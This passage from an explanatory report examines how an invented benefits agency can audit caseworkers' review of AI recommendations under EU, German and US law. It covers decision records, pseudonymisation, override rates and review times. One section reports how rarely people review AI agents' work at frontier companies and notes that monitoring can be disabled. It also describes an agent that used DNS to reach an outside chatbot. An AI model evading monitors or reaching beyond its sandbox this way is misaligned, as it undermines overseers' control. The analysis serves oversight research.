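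The Act's preamble gives anger, sadness, excitement and satisfaction as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, citing systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Attention doesn't clearly fit either category. Drooping eyelids suggest fatigue, but software that scores a caseworker as bored or disengaged infers something much closer to an emotion.

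The guidelines' closest examples come from education, where the same ban applies. Under the guidelines, an emotion recognition system that infers students' interest and attention is prohibited, but software that only tracks where a student looks during an online exam is permitted because it infers no emotion. By analogy, the agency could perhaps record that a caseworker's eyes passed over the medical evidence without breaking the ban, but buying a product that turns the same data into an "engagement score" would be risky. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

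Relabelling the score as a measure of fatigue would create new legal problems. Information about someone's fatigue may count as health data, which the GDPR allows employers to use only under narrow exceptions. The Commission also reads the AI Act's safety exception narrowly, as covering the protection of life and health. A wrong benefit decision can do great harm, but that harm is very different from a lorry crash.

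Even if a tool avoids the ban, it is high-risk under the Act if it uses AI to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency would have to assign people to oversee the system that monitors its reviewers.

### Co-determination in Germany

German employers often need agreement from staff before monitoring them. Employees in a private company can elect a works council, which has a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The employer cannot introduce such a device unless the council agrees or a conciliation board, with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair, rules on the dispute. Staff councils in public bodies have similar rights.

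The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed to monitor" as "capable of monitoring". Ordinary case software that logs who did what usually meets this test, even if the employer never intends to look at the log. But in January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court held that a works council could not stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the company had no access to the data. If the company had supplied the accounts and could read the logs, the council would have had a much better case.

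Some monitoring is unlawful even if the two sides agree to it. In April 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a system for measuring the workload of an insurer's claims handlers, although a conciliation board had approved it. The system continuously recorded each handler's work steps throughout the working day. The court found that the constant pressure was a serious intrusion that the employer's interests did not outweigh. This decision is a better warning for the agency than one about warehouses, because claims handlers do work very like that of the invented caseworkers. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024 that works agreements must meet the GDPR's own requirements, including necessity.

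German courts have been less consistent about whether employers may use data they should not have collected. In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer rely on keystrokes and regular screenshots recorded from a web developer's computer, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a serious breach when it installed the monitoring software. In 2023, however, the same court held that footage from openly visible cameras could generally be used as evidence of deliberate misconduct even if the surveillance had not fully complied with data protection law. Not collecting monitoring data therefore protects staff better than promising not to use it against them.

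### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers both human oversight and worker data. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive also makes it easier for them to claim employee status.

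The EU's Platform Work Directive is more specific about oversight than the AI Act in several respects. A platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. At least every two years, it must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks.

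The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline or other bad treatment for doing their job. This addresses the fear, described earlier, that a file of overrides might count against the person who made them. The protection would not stop an employer from collecting the file, but an overseer could challenge a dismissal that relied on it. The AI Act's rules for deployers contain no comparable protection.

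The directive forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. Platforms also may not collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, try to predict whether workers will join a union or otherwise exercise fundamental rights, or infer sensitive facts such as a worker's health or religion. The ban on emotional data is wider than the AI Act's because it is not limited to biometric data and has no exception for safety.

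Those limits protect people who do platform work, who are often not the people overseeing the system. If Uber's software flags a driver for fraud and an employee checks the flag, the directive limits what Uber may process about the driver. The employee's clicks fall under the GDPR and ordinary labour law. The directive could protect a freelancer who checks AI answers through a platform such as Outlier, because it can cover platforms even if all the work happens online. It would not necessarily settle noyb's complaint about identity checks. It bans identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, but permits comparing one person's face with that person's own document if the GDPR allows it.

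Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, as Haász reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had done so in part. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them.

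The delay matters because a directive does not normally impose duties on a private company until national law does. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a driver in Germany may not yet be able to enforce all these rules against a platform. The agency is not a platform, so the directive does not directly protect its caseworkers in any country. The agency can still adopt the directive's most useful idea by writing into its own rules that no one may suffer for a good-faith override.

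### Plans in Brussels and London

The Commission is considering similar protection for ordinary employees. Its planned Quality Jobs Act would include a chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or assess work. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that the Commission had not adopted the proposal as of 30 November 2026, and that the responsible vice-president hoped it would do so in early December. The Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text after that, so employers designing systems now cannot rely on the act.

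Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing laws leave a gap. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, the AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI, and an employer can obey the GDPR while still setting unreasonable targets. They want the new law to ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review. Their point about targets also applies to the agency, which could collect very little data about its caseworkers, delete it promptly, and still give them too many cases to review properly.

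Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) describes a UK government consultation on whether further intervention is needed on technologies that monitor, manage or make decisions about workers. The consultation emphasises the benefits of involving workers. For now, British employers have to follow the UK GDPR and the principles in *Bărbulescu*.

### Weaker limits in the United States

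No US federal law requires private employers in general to show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages but has exceptions for consent and ordinary business use. Some states go further. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but notice is easy to provide and leaves employers fairly free to monitor afterwards. Illinois requires private companies to obtain written consent before they collect iris scans or face geometry, and people can sue companies that do not. Larger businesses in California must tell workers what data they collect and give them access to it.

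Public employees have some constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but it is weaker than the protection in *Bărbulescu*. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a California city read a police officer's pager messages to find out whether its monthly limit on texts was too low. Many of the messages were personal, and some were sexual. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the search was reasonable because it had a legitimate work purpose and was not excessive in scope. The Court refused to require the city to use the least intrusive method. A European court would normally have asked whether the city could have answered its question without reading the messages.

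The difference causes trouble for companies that operate in both the US and Europe. In April 2026 Meta began recording keystrokes, clicks and screen contents on US employees' computers to train AI agents. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reports that the programme also captured emails and chats with European colleagues, which could conflict with the GDPR. An employer that records only its American reviewers could have the same problem whenever a European colleague's message appears on a reviewer's screen.

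### Sorting the agency's data

For the agency in the example, assumed here to be in the EU, case records are the easiest data to justify. The agency needs to know what the system recommended, what the caseworker decided, when, and why. It would keep most of this information to administer benefits even without AI, and it may need the record to show an applicant that a person made the decision. To prevent reuse, the agency should state that the records are not for assessing caseworkers' performance and restrict who can search them by caseworker's name.

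Timings are a harder case. Recording only how long each application was open is far less intrusive than logging every pause, but 1,500 such records per caseworker, covering nearly the whole working year, would start to resemble the system that the German court struck down. The agency could instead collect timings for two announced weeks each quarter, calculate team figures and delete the individual ones. The team figures would show whether caseworkers have twenty minutes per application or six, which depends mostly on the agency's staffing.

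Continuous keystroke logging would probably fail the necessity test. It would capture passwords and private messages along with the work, and the agency can use the case software to learn whether a caseworker opened a file or changed a decision. Counting keystrokes without recording which keys were pressed is less invasive but also less useful, since a caseworker who reads carefully may type nothing.

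Screen recording can show how someone moves through a case, but at one image a minute and 1,600 working hours a year, the agency would collect 96,000 images of each caseworker's screen, or 3.84 million in total. Many would show applicants' medical and financial details, so the agency would be copying sensitive data about the public to monitor its staff. Recording a short, announced session with invented applications would avoid most of this, and could help the agency find out, for example, whether the screen layout hides evidence that caseworkers need.

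Gaze data is the hardest to justify. It is continuous and intimate, it reveals little about judgment, and turning it into an attention score may violate the AI Act's ban. The agency could perhaps support a small study in which outside researchers track the eyes of volunteers working on invented cases and managers never learn who took part. Caseworkers could then refuse without consequences, so this is one of the few workplace situations where consent might be valid.

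## Keeping a record of each reviewed decision

Case records are the easiest data for the agency to justify, so it should get as much evidence as it can from them before collecting anything more intrusive. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a useful standard. A decision record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the documents it cites can explain the decision, see how far it applies, work through it again and challenge it. The decision itself may still be wrong, but an honest record of it is valuable to an auditor because it allows someone to find the mistake.

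### Eight fields

This invented record is for one of the 1,800 applications a year on which a caseworker overrides the system.

| Field | Sample entry | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Application A-20417, file version 3: form, two payslips, tenancy agreement | Whether review catches errors, since a second person can decide the case again |
| AI output | Refuse: income above the limit | Whether review catches errors, when compared with the second person's decision |
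| System version | Model 4.2, settings of 12 January | Whether review catches errors in this version or only in an older one |
| What the reviewer was shown | Screen layout 7: recommendation visible from the start, no confidence score. Both payslips opened. Options: approve, change, refer. No manager's sign-off needed | Power to intervene; lack of judgment, if the caseworker opened nothing |
| Action | Changed to "grant"; took effect | Power to intervene |
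| Reason | "Income limit: the system counted the February payslip twice. Counted once, income is below the limit." | Judgment, weakly; error-catching, if a second person confirms it |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 10:42 | That the reason dates from the decision |
| Pseudonym | R-7Q4 | Competence, once someone matches the code to a training record |

The sample reason is good because anyone with the file can check it. "I disagree with the recommendation" would also fill the field, but it would give a reader nothing to check. If the caseworker had wrongly approved the refusal, the record would look the same as one for a correct approval, and only someone who decided the case again would find the error.

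The input field should point to a fixed version of the file. Copying the documents into the record would duplicate the applicant's financial details, and a link to the current file might show a payslip that arrived after the decision.

Organisations are most likely to omit from the record what the reviewer was shown. Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may not be able to show what was on the screen. One participant, Royce Priem, points out that nobody can later reconstruct what the clinician saw, or whether intervention was still possible, unless it was recorded at the time.

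Details of the screen can affect the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, warns that a risk score in red can suggest fraud where there is none. It also gives the hypothetical example of a manager who sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it in the system. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the finished version of the draft in July 2025. The agency can account for both problems by keeping one copy of each screen layout and noting in each record which layout and options the caseworker had.

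The AI output and the caseworker's action need separate fields, so that the final decision does not overwrite the recommendation. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) goes further, with a demonstration record of an equipment fault that includes the system's scores before and after review. The system first scored a faulty sensor (0.91) above a faulty linkage (0.84). The reviewer rejected one argument and added a piece of evidence, giving a short reason for each, and the sensor's score fell to −1.02. The reviewer then authorised the linkage as the cause. A reader of the record can see that the reviewer's steps changed the result. The agency's system may not produce such scores, but its record of output, action and reason follows the same idea.

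A year of exact timestamps would reveal a caseworker's pace and breaks, so the agency could keep the exact times for appeals and give analysts only the dates.

Software can check that a record is complete, but that is a low standard. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. The automatic format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank. Stricter checks can catch blanks, but none of them can catch a false record. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records or falsified them. Tamper-proofing would not help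 if an entry was false when it was written.

### Keystrokes, mouse paths and screen video

Keystroke logs, mouse paths and screen video would make the file far larger and add almost no useful information. A keystroke log could show that a caseworker typed a reason instead of pasting it, but the caseworker could have retyped a chatbot's answer. Mouse paths show where the pointer went, which may have little to do with where the caseworker was looking, and someone who reads a printout leaves no path. Screen video shows what was on display, but the agency can learn that from the layout number and the list of opened documents.

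None of the three helps to show that the caseworker was competent or that the decision was correct. At most, they could show that a caseworker did nothing, and the record already shows that when nobody has opened the payslips.

### Separating the name from the decision

The code R-7Q4 protects a caseworker only if few people can look it up. The agency should keep the key, the table that matches codes to names, apart from the records. Someone outside the caseworkers' chain of management should hold it, such as a records officer in another department. The data protection officer should check the lookups rather than hold the key, because that officer has to supervise how the agency uses personal data.

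Written rules should then list the events that permit a lookup, such as an appeal that depends on who made the decision, evidence from elsewhere that points to a bribe, or a caseworker's request for their own data. A low override rate or a slow week would not be grounds for a lookup. An auditor who wants to know whether R-7Q4 was competent does not need the name, because the records officer can confirm that the person assigned that code had finished the required training before 9 March.

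The caseworker should hear about a lookup before it happens. If a warning would ruin a misconduct investigation, the agency should tell the caseworker as soon as that danger has passed. The records officer should log every lookup and the reason for it, and staff representatives should be able to check the log.

Changing each caseworker's code every quarter seems a reasonable compromise between protecting caseworkers and being able to spot patterns in their reviews. If one person keeps R-7Q4 all year, a single lookup exposes all 1,500 of their decisions. With quarterly codes, it exposes about 375. A new code for every case would protect caseworkers best, but then nobody could notice that one person had approved hundreds of applications without opening any of them.

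Suppose applicants have six months to appeal. The agency could delete each quarter's key six months after the quarter ends, except for entries still needed for open appeals. It could delete the exact times then too, and keep the rest of the record until the auditor has finished with that year. The deletion also has to cover backups and the caseworker's name in the case software, which needs the name while a case is open. If the name stays there afterwards, anyone with access to both systems can match their records by application number and identify the caseworker without the key.

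The records remain personal data for the agency as long as it can link the codes to names. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient, because it depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the person. The records might therefore not be personal data for an auditor who has no way to get the key. Even after the agency destroys the key, a rota, a signature on a decision letter or a distinctive way of writing reasons could identify R-7Q4 to a colleague, so the agency should not call the records anonymous just because the key is gone.

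### Reconstructing one case against a deadline

An agency can keep all these records and still be unable to find them when somebody asks. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas (2026) proposes a regular exercise to find out. People from several departments take one recent case and reconstruct it, by a deadline, as a small file that an independent reader can follow from start to finish. The file should contain:

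- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action and any human edits
- the system in force at the time, with its version, instructions, main settings and approved changes
- the inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible for review and escalation, the checks that took place, how the system was performing, and any later changes with the reasons for them

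Bouzoukas suggests setting the deadline according to the risk, with 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The responsible person can be the head of the service, so the agency can run the whole drill without looking up R-7Q4. If the team can't finish without the caseworker's name, the agency's separation of names from decisions doesn't work in practice.

A failed drill points to a gap in the agency's controls, but Bouzoukas stresses that it does not prove wrongdoing. The missing piece might simply be a settings file that an engineer overwrote. Bouzoukas wants the agency to make someone responsible for the repair and then test again.

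A pass means that the records for one case exist and that people can find and understand them. It is weak evidence about the other 59,999 applications. If one record in ten had a serious gap, twelve monthly drills on randomly chosen cases would have a 28% chance of missing the problem. That chance is higher if the agency picks the cases itself, so an auditor should choose them. A pass also doesn't show whether the caseworker thought about the application, since a careless approval can be well documented.

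When the caseworker's reason is missing from the file, the team should leave the gap and count it, and must not ask the caseworker to fill it in. US courts distrust explanations that an agency adds after its decision. Brandes similarly argues that a record written later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has an algorithm called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but do not have to explain why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group based its analysis on documents it obtained from the Home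 Office under freedom of information law.

The Home Office gives a more reassuring account, quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. It says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one and can accept or reject it, and that there are no targets for either. The absence of targets removes one kind of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting it. When Privacy International (2025) complained to the regulator about IPIC and another tool, Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor with clients in immigration detention, said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. One would expect this if the software does not prompt officials for them.

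Privacy International and Bloom both criticise the tool, but the unequal rule comes from the Home Office's own documents. How much the rule changes decisions remains unknown, because measuring that would require a comparison with officials who have to explain both choices, or neither. Chiusi (2026) reports in *Automated Discrimination* that the immigration system was still trialling or using IPIC in October 2026.

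The same rule would damage the agency's evidence even if it changed no decisions. If only overrides need a reason, 58,200 approvals a year would have none, and the 2,200 errors that caseworkers missed in the earlier example would all be among them. The rule also slows caseworkers down when they disagree. If a caseworker has six minutes per application and a reason takes two minutes to write, disagreeing takes a third longer than agreeing.

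### Reasons for approvals

Requiring a reason every time would remove the imbalance. But at two minutes each, 60,000 reasons would take 2,000 hours, more than one caseworker's working year, and many would soon become stock phrases. Online platforms in the EU already have to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes drew 25 of these statements, each from a different platform, had a language model grade them, then checked the grades by hand. In 18 of them, Brandes found no free text that explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, but it suggests that requiring reasons can produce many statements that don't explain the decision.

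The agency could instead ask for reasons on a random 5% of approvals. Caseworkers would then write about 2,900 reasons a year, or 73 each, which would take about 97 hours in total. The software should ask after the caseworker has chosen "approve" and before the decision takes effect. Caseworkers then couldn't know in advance which approvals they would have to explain, and one who found nothing to write could still reconsider.

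This produces useful evidence but does little to reduce the imbalance, because an approval would take only six extra seconds on average and an override would still take two minutes. Sampling overrides at 5% too would make the effort equal, but the agency would lose about 1,700 explanations of what its system may be getting wrong.

The agency would do better to require a written reason for every refusal, whatever the system recommended, since it will usually have to tell people why it refused them a benefit anyway. Accepting a recommended refusal would then take as much writing as refusing against the system's advice. Caseworkers in a hurry might grant too many applications to avoid writing reasons, and the agency could check for that by using its random sample on grants.

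### Recording a judgment before the AI's output appears

A caseworker who writes a reason after seeing the recommendation may just repeat it, as happened in many answers in the trial with the coding agent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, AI predictions shifted people's judgments towards the AI's answer whether or not the system was accurate, and time pressure appeared to strengthen the effect.

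The software can avoid this by hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has entered a decision. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that does this and then shows the two assessments side by side. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a lighter check, in which reviewers make several decisions before the algorithm does and the organisation compares the results. The record then contains the reviewer's first answer, the AI's output and the final answer, which together are much better evidence of independent judgment than a paragraph of reasons.

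Answering first is less certain to improve decisions, because it did not help the physicians in the heart-recording experiment when the system was always wrong. The agency should therefore use first answers to measure the system's influence, without assuming that they reduce it.

First answers are also sensitive, because together they record each caseworker's unaided mistakes. Collecting them for only a sample of applications would limit both the intrusion and the extra work. If each caseworker gave first answers on 20 applications a quarter, the agency would have 3,200 a year. It could store them under separate codes and delete the individual answers once it had calculated team figures. Recording caseworkers' confidence as well might help to explain why someone switched to the AI's answer, but that hardly justifies documenting their self-doubt. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting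 Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching.

The agency could learn nothing about the system's influence from most first answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer and the AI's advice agree, because the person may have followed the advice or reached the same view independently. If the two matched in 90% of the agency's sample, the agency could tell whether a caseworker switched to the AI's advice or kept their own answer in only 320 cases a year. For the rest, as for ordinary approvals, the agency can prove what the caseworker decided, what was on the screen and in what order things happened, but it can only infer whether the caseworker was paying attention and thinking independently.

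## Reading coverage, override rates and review times

The agency can report three figures from its combined case records without looking up anyone's name: coverage (the share of AI outputs that a person reviews), the override rate (the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject) and the average time per review. All three are better evidence of poor review than of good review. If people review only a tenth of the outputs, they cannot catch the mistakes in the rest, but they could review every output and still miss every mistake.

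### How much any person sees

The agency's coverage depends on what it counts as an output. If only recommendations count, coverage is 100%, because a caseworker has to approve each one before it takes effect. If the system also sorted applications by urgency, as in the earlier example, and nobody checked the sorting, people would review 60,000 of 120,000 outputs, and coverage would be 50%. An auditor should ask for a list of everything the system decides or ranks before looking at the percentage.

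Coverage is far lower inside the companies that develop AI, where large numbers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) now write code and run experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), compiles what the companies have published about their in-house agents. Automated monitors read the agents' work and flag anything suspicious, and people then review a small share of the flagged work. OpenAI's March 2026 account implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' trajectories (the step-by-step records of their work) went to a person for review, or at most one in 10,000.

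The figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are lower still. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in a thousand. From that rate, Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read roughly one transcript in one to two million.

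That last figure is an estimate. The number of flags covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and comes from a different company document than the number of human reviews, so the two may not describe quite the same activity. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that monitoring does not reach all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Any runs that were not monitored would be missing from the total, making coverage even lower than the estimate.

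Oversight can be good even when coverage is low. The share of all errors caught is the share that reaches a reviewer multiplied by the share of those the reviewer recognises. If the agency reviewed a random half of its recommendations and caught 60% of the errors among them, it would catch 30% of all errors. A good filter could do much better than a random sample. If nearly every dangerous run were among Anthropic's 50, reading those 50 might be enough.

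The published evidence does not show whether they are the right 50. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI summarises the flagged work and people review it, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. They propose using planted errors to find out. For now, the coverage figures show that people do not check most of the agents' work directly, and that oversight depends mainly on the automated monitors. The coverage figures also take away almost none of the reviewers' privacy, since they are counts of transcripts and not records of what any reviewer did.

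### How long a flagged problem waits

Coverage does not show whether people act in time. For that, the same report proposes a measure called time-to-review-and-patch, which adds up three delays:

1. from the agent's action to the monitor's flag
2. from the flag to the start of human review
3. from the start of review to a fix

OpenAI has disclosed an incident in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Almost nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so OpenAI would have left out most of it by reporting only the three minutes staff took to open the alert.

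Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat a sudden rise in this time as an alarm, because it could mean that an incident has overwhelmed the reviewers. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks, during which the agents could continue to act.

The example is probably too pessimistic. Fifty is the number of cases that reach Anthropic's reviewers in an ordinary week, after software has filtered out likely false alarms. The reviewers may be able to handle more, and the report acknowledges that they could speed up in an emergency. A company could run a drill to find out how many cases its reviewers can actually handle.

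The measure also covers only the problems that a monitor flags. A company whose monitor missed the worst behaviour and flagged only trivial matters could report an excellent time. A quick fix doesn't mean that the reviewer made the right decision, either. The figure is useful alongside evidence about what the monitors miss, but could mislead on its own.

At the agency, the measure works better for faults in the system than for mistakes in single cases. Suppose an update on 1 March makes the system refuse too many applicants from one district. A weekly report shows the pattern on 8 March, an analyst investigates on 10 March, and the agency suspends the system on 24 March, 23 days after the update. The system made about 3,800 recommendations in that time. An auditor can see from those dates that the agency noticed the problem quickly but was slow to suspend the system, without learning anything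 about how an individual caseworker works.

### What a 3% override rate can mean

The override rate looks more informative than coverage because it counts occasions on which people disagreed with the system. But it mixes good overrides with bad ones. If *e* is the system's error rate, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the override rate *o* is:

*o = e·h + (1 − e)·f*

The first part counts errors that reviewers caught, and the second counts correct outputs they rejected. The agency knows that *o* is 3%, but with an error rate of 5%, very different kinds of review would produce that figure.

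| How caseworkers review | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 3,000 | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override is right | 60% | 0% | 1,800 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Mixed, as in the earlier example | 27% | 1.8% | 800 | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Overrides are random | 3% | 3% | 90 | 1,710 | 4,620 |

Each row adds up to 1,800 overrides. In the last row, the caseworkers override at random, rejecting 3% of correct and incorrect recommendations alike, so they catch only 90 of the 3,000 errors. If each override flips the outcome, they also turn 1,710 correct recommendations into wrong decisions, and applicants would be much better off if the caseworkers approved everything. An auditor who saw only the override rate could not tell this office from the one in the first row.

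False alarms matter so much because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. With the agency's numbers, the formula rearranges to *h* = 60% − 19*f*, so each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate lowers the detection rate by 19 points.

The auditor can use the same equation to set an upper limit on the detection rate. Since *f* cannot be negative, the detection rate cannot exceed 60%, so the caseworkers missed at least 1,200 errors. The detection rate could be as low as zero, because the caseworkers could have reached the 3% override rate by rejecting only correct recommendations.

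To use this limit, the auditor needs the error rate, which ordinary records do not contain. To estimate it, a second person could decide a random sample of cases again. If about 20 recommendations in a sample of 400 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3.3% and 7.6%. The limit on detection could therefore be as low as 40% or as high as 90%. A larger sample would narrow the range. Reviewing 400 cases at twenty minutes each takes 133 hours, but it examines decisions rather than the people who made them.

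Comparing override rates over time is risky for a similar reason. Suppose the provider cuts the system's error rate from 5% to 2%. If caseworkers still catch 60% of errors and raise no false alarms, overrides fall from 1,800 to 720 a year. A manager might conclude that the caseworkers had stopped paying attention, even though they were reviewing as well as before. A sharp fall with no change to the system or the mix of applicants would be a better reason to investigate.

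Some managers in the Polish unemployment service discouraged or forbade overrides, so a low override rate in their offices could have meant only that staff were following orders.

The override rate could also have missed real human influence. According to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the service collected 24 pieces of information about each jobseeker, at registration and in a computer-based interview, and the software gave each a score from 0 to 8. An adviser who expected the software to put someone in the wrong category could have recorded an interview answer differently to produce the "right" one, leaving nothing to override. A count of overrides could not have detected this if it happened. An auditor of such a system would need to know who enters the information as well as who can change the result. The government decided to scrap the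 system by December 2019 after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

### The dispute over Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review times are at the centre of a lawsuit against Cigna, a US health insurer. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used an algorithm called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then sued. They allege that Cigna's policies promised decisions by a medical director, but that the medical directors did not review patients' claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses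 it.

No trial has tested those claims. A federal court in California allowed the class action to proceed on 31 March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), but did not establish that the allegations were true. One plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs who hope to represent a larger group. Later that month, the two sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) says that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposes a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to recognise the larger group. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

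If the reported figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials, an average of 1.2 seconds each. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time, so such a figure could disprove individual review if it includes all the time the doctors spent on those claims. A doctor might study a group of similar claims for an hour and then sign 3,000 denials together, also averaging 1.2 seconds each. The doctor would have thought about the group, but still not about each patient. A court or auditor would therefore need to know when the timing started and what work the doctors did before that.

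A very short review time can show that a caseworker didn't properly review a case. The agency could measure how long it takes to read the minimum needed to decide the simplest kind of case, perhaps one payslip and the income limit. If that takes 20 seconds, an approval after two seconds involved no real review unless the caseworker had read the file earlier or on paper. The minimum time has to be low, because a five-minute minimum would mostly flag experienced caseworkers handling easy applications.

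Long review times cannot prove that caseworkers read the files, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. An adequate average also doesn't show that most reviews are long enough. If caseworkers spent one minute on each of 50,000 applications and nearly 48 minutes on each of another 10,000, the average would be 8.8 minutes.

The number of approvals that took less than the minimum review time is more useful than the average review time. The agency can count these approvals for each team during the short, announced timing periods suggested earlier.

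### Dividing staff hours by cases

The agency can calculate an upper limit on the average review time without timing anyone. Suppose its rosters set aside 220 hours a year for each of the 40 caseworkers to review AI recommendations, and the rest of their time goes on interviews, phone calls and other work. That makes 8,800 hours for 60,000 cases, or 8.8 minutes per case. The average review cannot have been longer than that unless caseworkers worked unrecorded hours.

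The real average will be lower. If illness and training take up a tenth of the hours, it falls to 7.9 minutes, and writing reasons and waiting for files to open reduce it further. An auditor can compare the limit with what the agency has promised without settling these details. If the agency promised twenty minutes per application in its impact assessment, it would need 20,000 hours. Its 8,800 hours are enough to give 26,400 applications, or 44%, the promised time. It must have either shortened the reviews or skipped some.

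This check reveals nothing about individual caseworkers, and it places responsibility for rushed reviews on the people who set staffing levels. It also works for past years if the rosters and case counts still exist.

The agency could still inflate the hours, for example by counting team meetings as review time or claiming 220 hours that caseworkers never had. The auditor should ask for the hours spent on every duty on the roster and add them up. If each caseworker works 1,600 hours a year and other tasks take 1,450, only 150 hours remain for review. That is 6,000 hours across the office, which lowers the limit to six minutes per case. Staff representatives can say whether the roster matches what people actually do.

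Yearly totals can also hide busy periods. If 9,000 applications arrive in January but the agency has only its usual 733 review hours that month, the limit for January is an average of 4.9 minutes per application. Calculating the limit by month poses little risk to reviewers' privacy, but the risk grows as the groups get smaller, since the figure for a "team" of one describes that person's work.

Like all timing evidence, the check cannot prove that people reviewed the cases. A limit of ten seconds would prove that they could not have, but a limit of an hour would show only that they had the opportunity. That opportunity is still part of the power to intervene, and the auditor can establish it from documents the agency already keeps for payroll and planning.

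### When users stop approving every step

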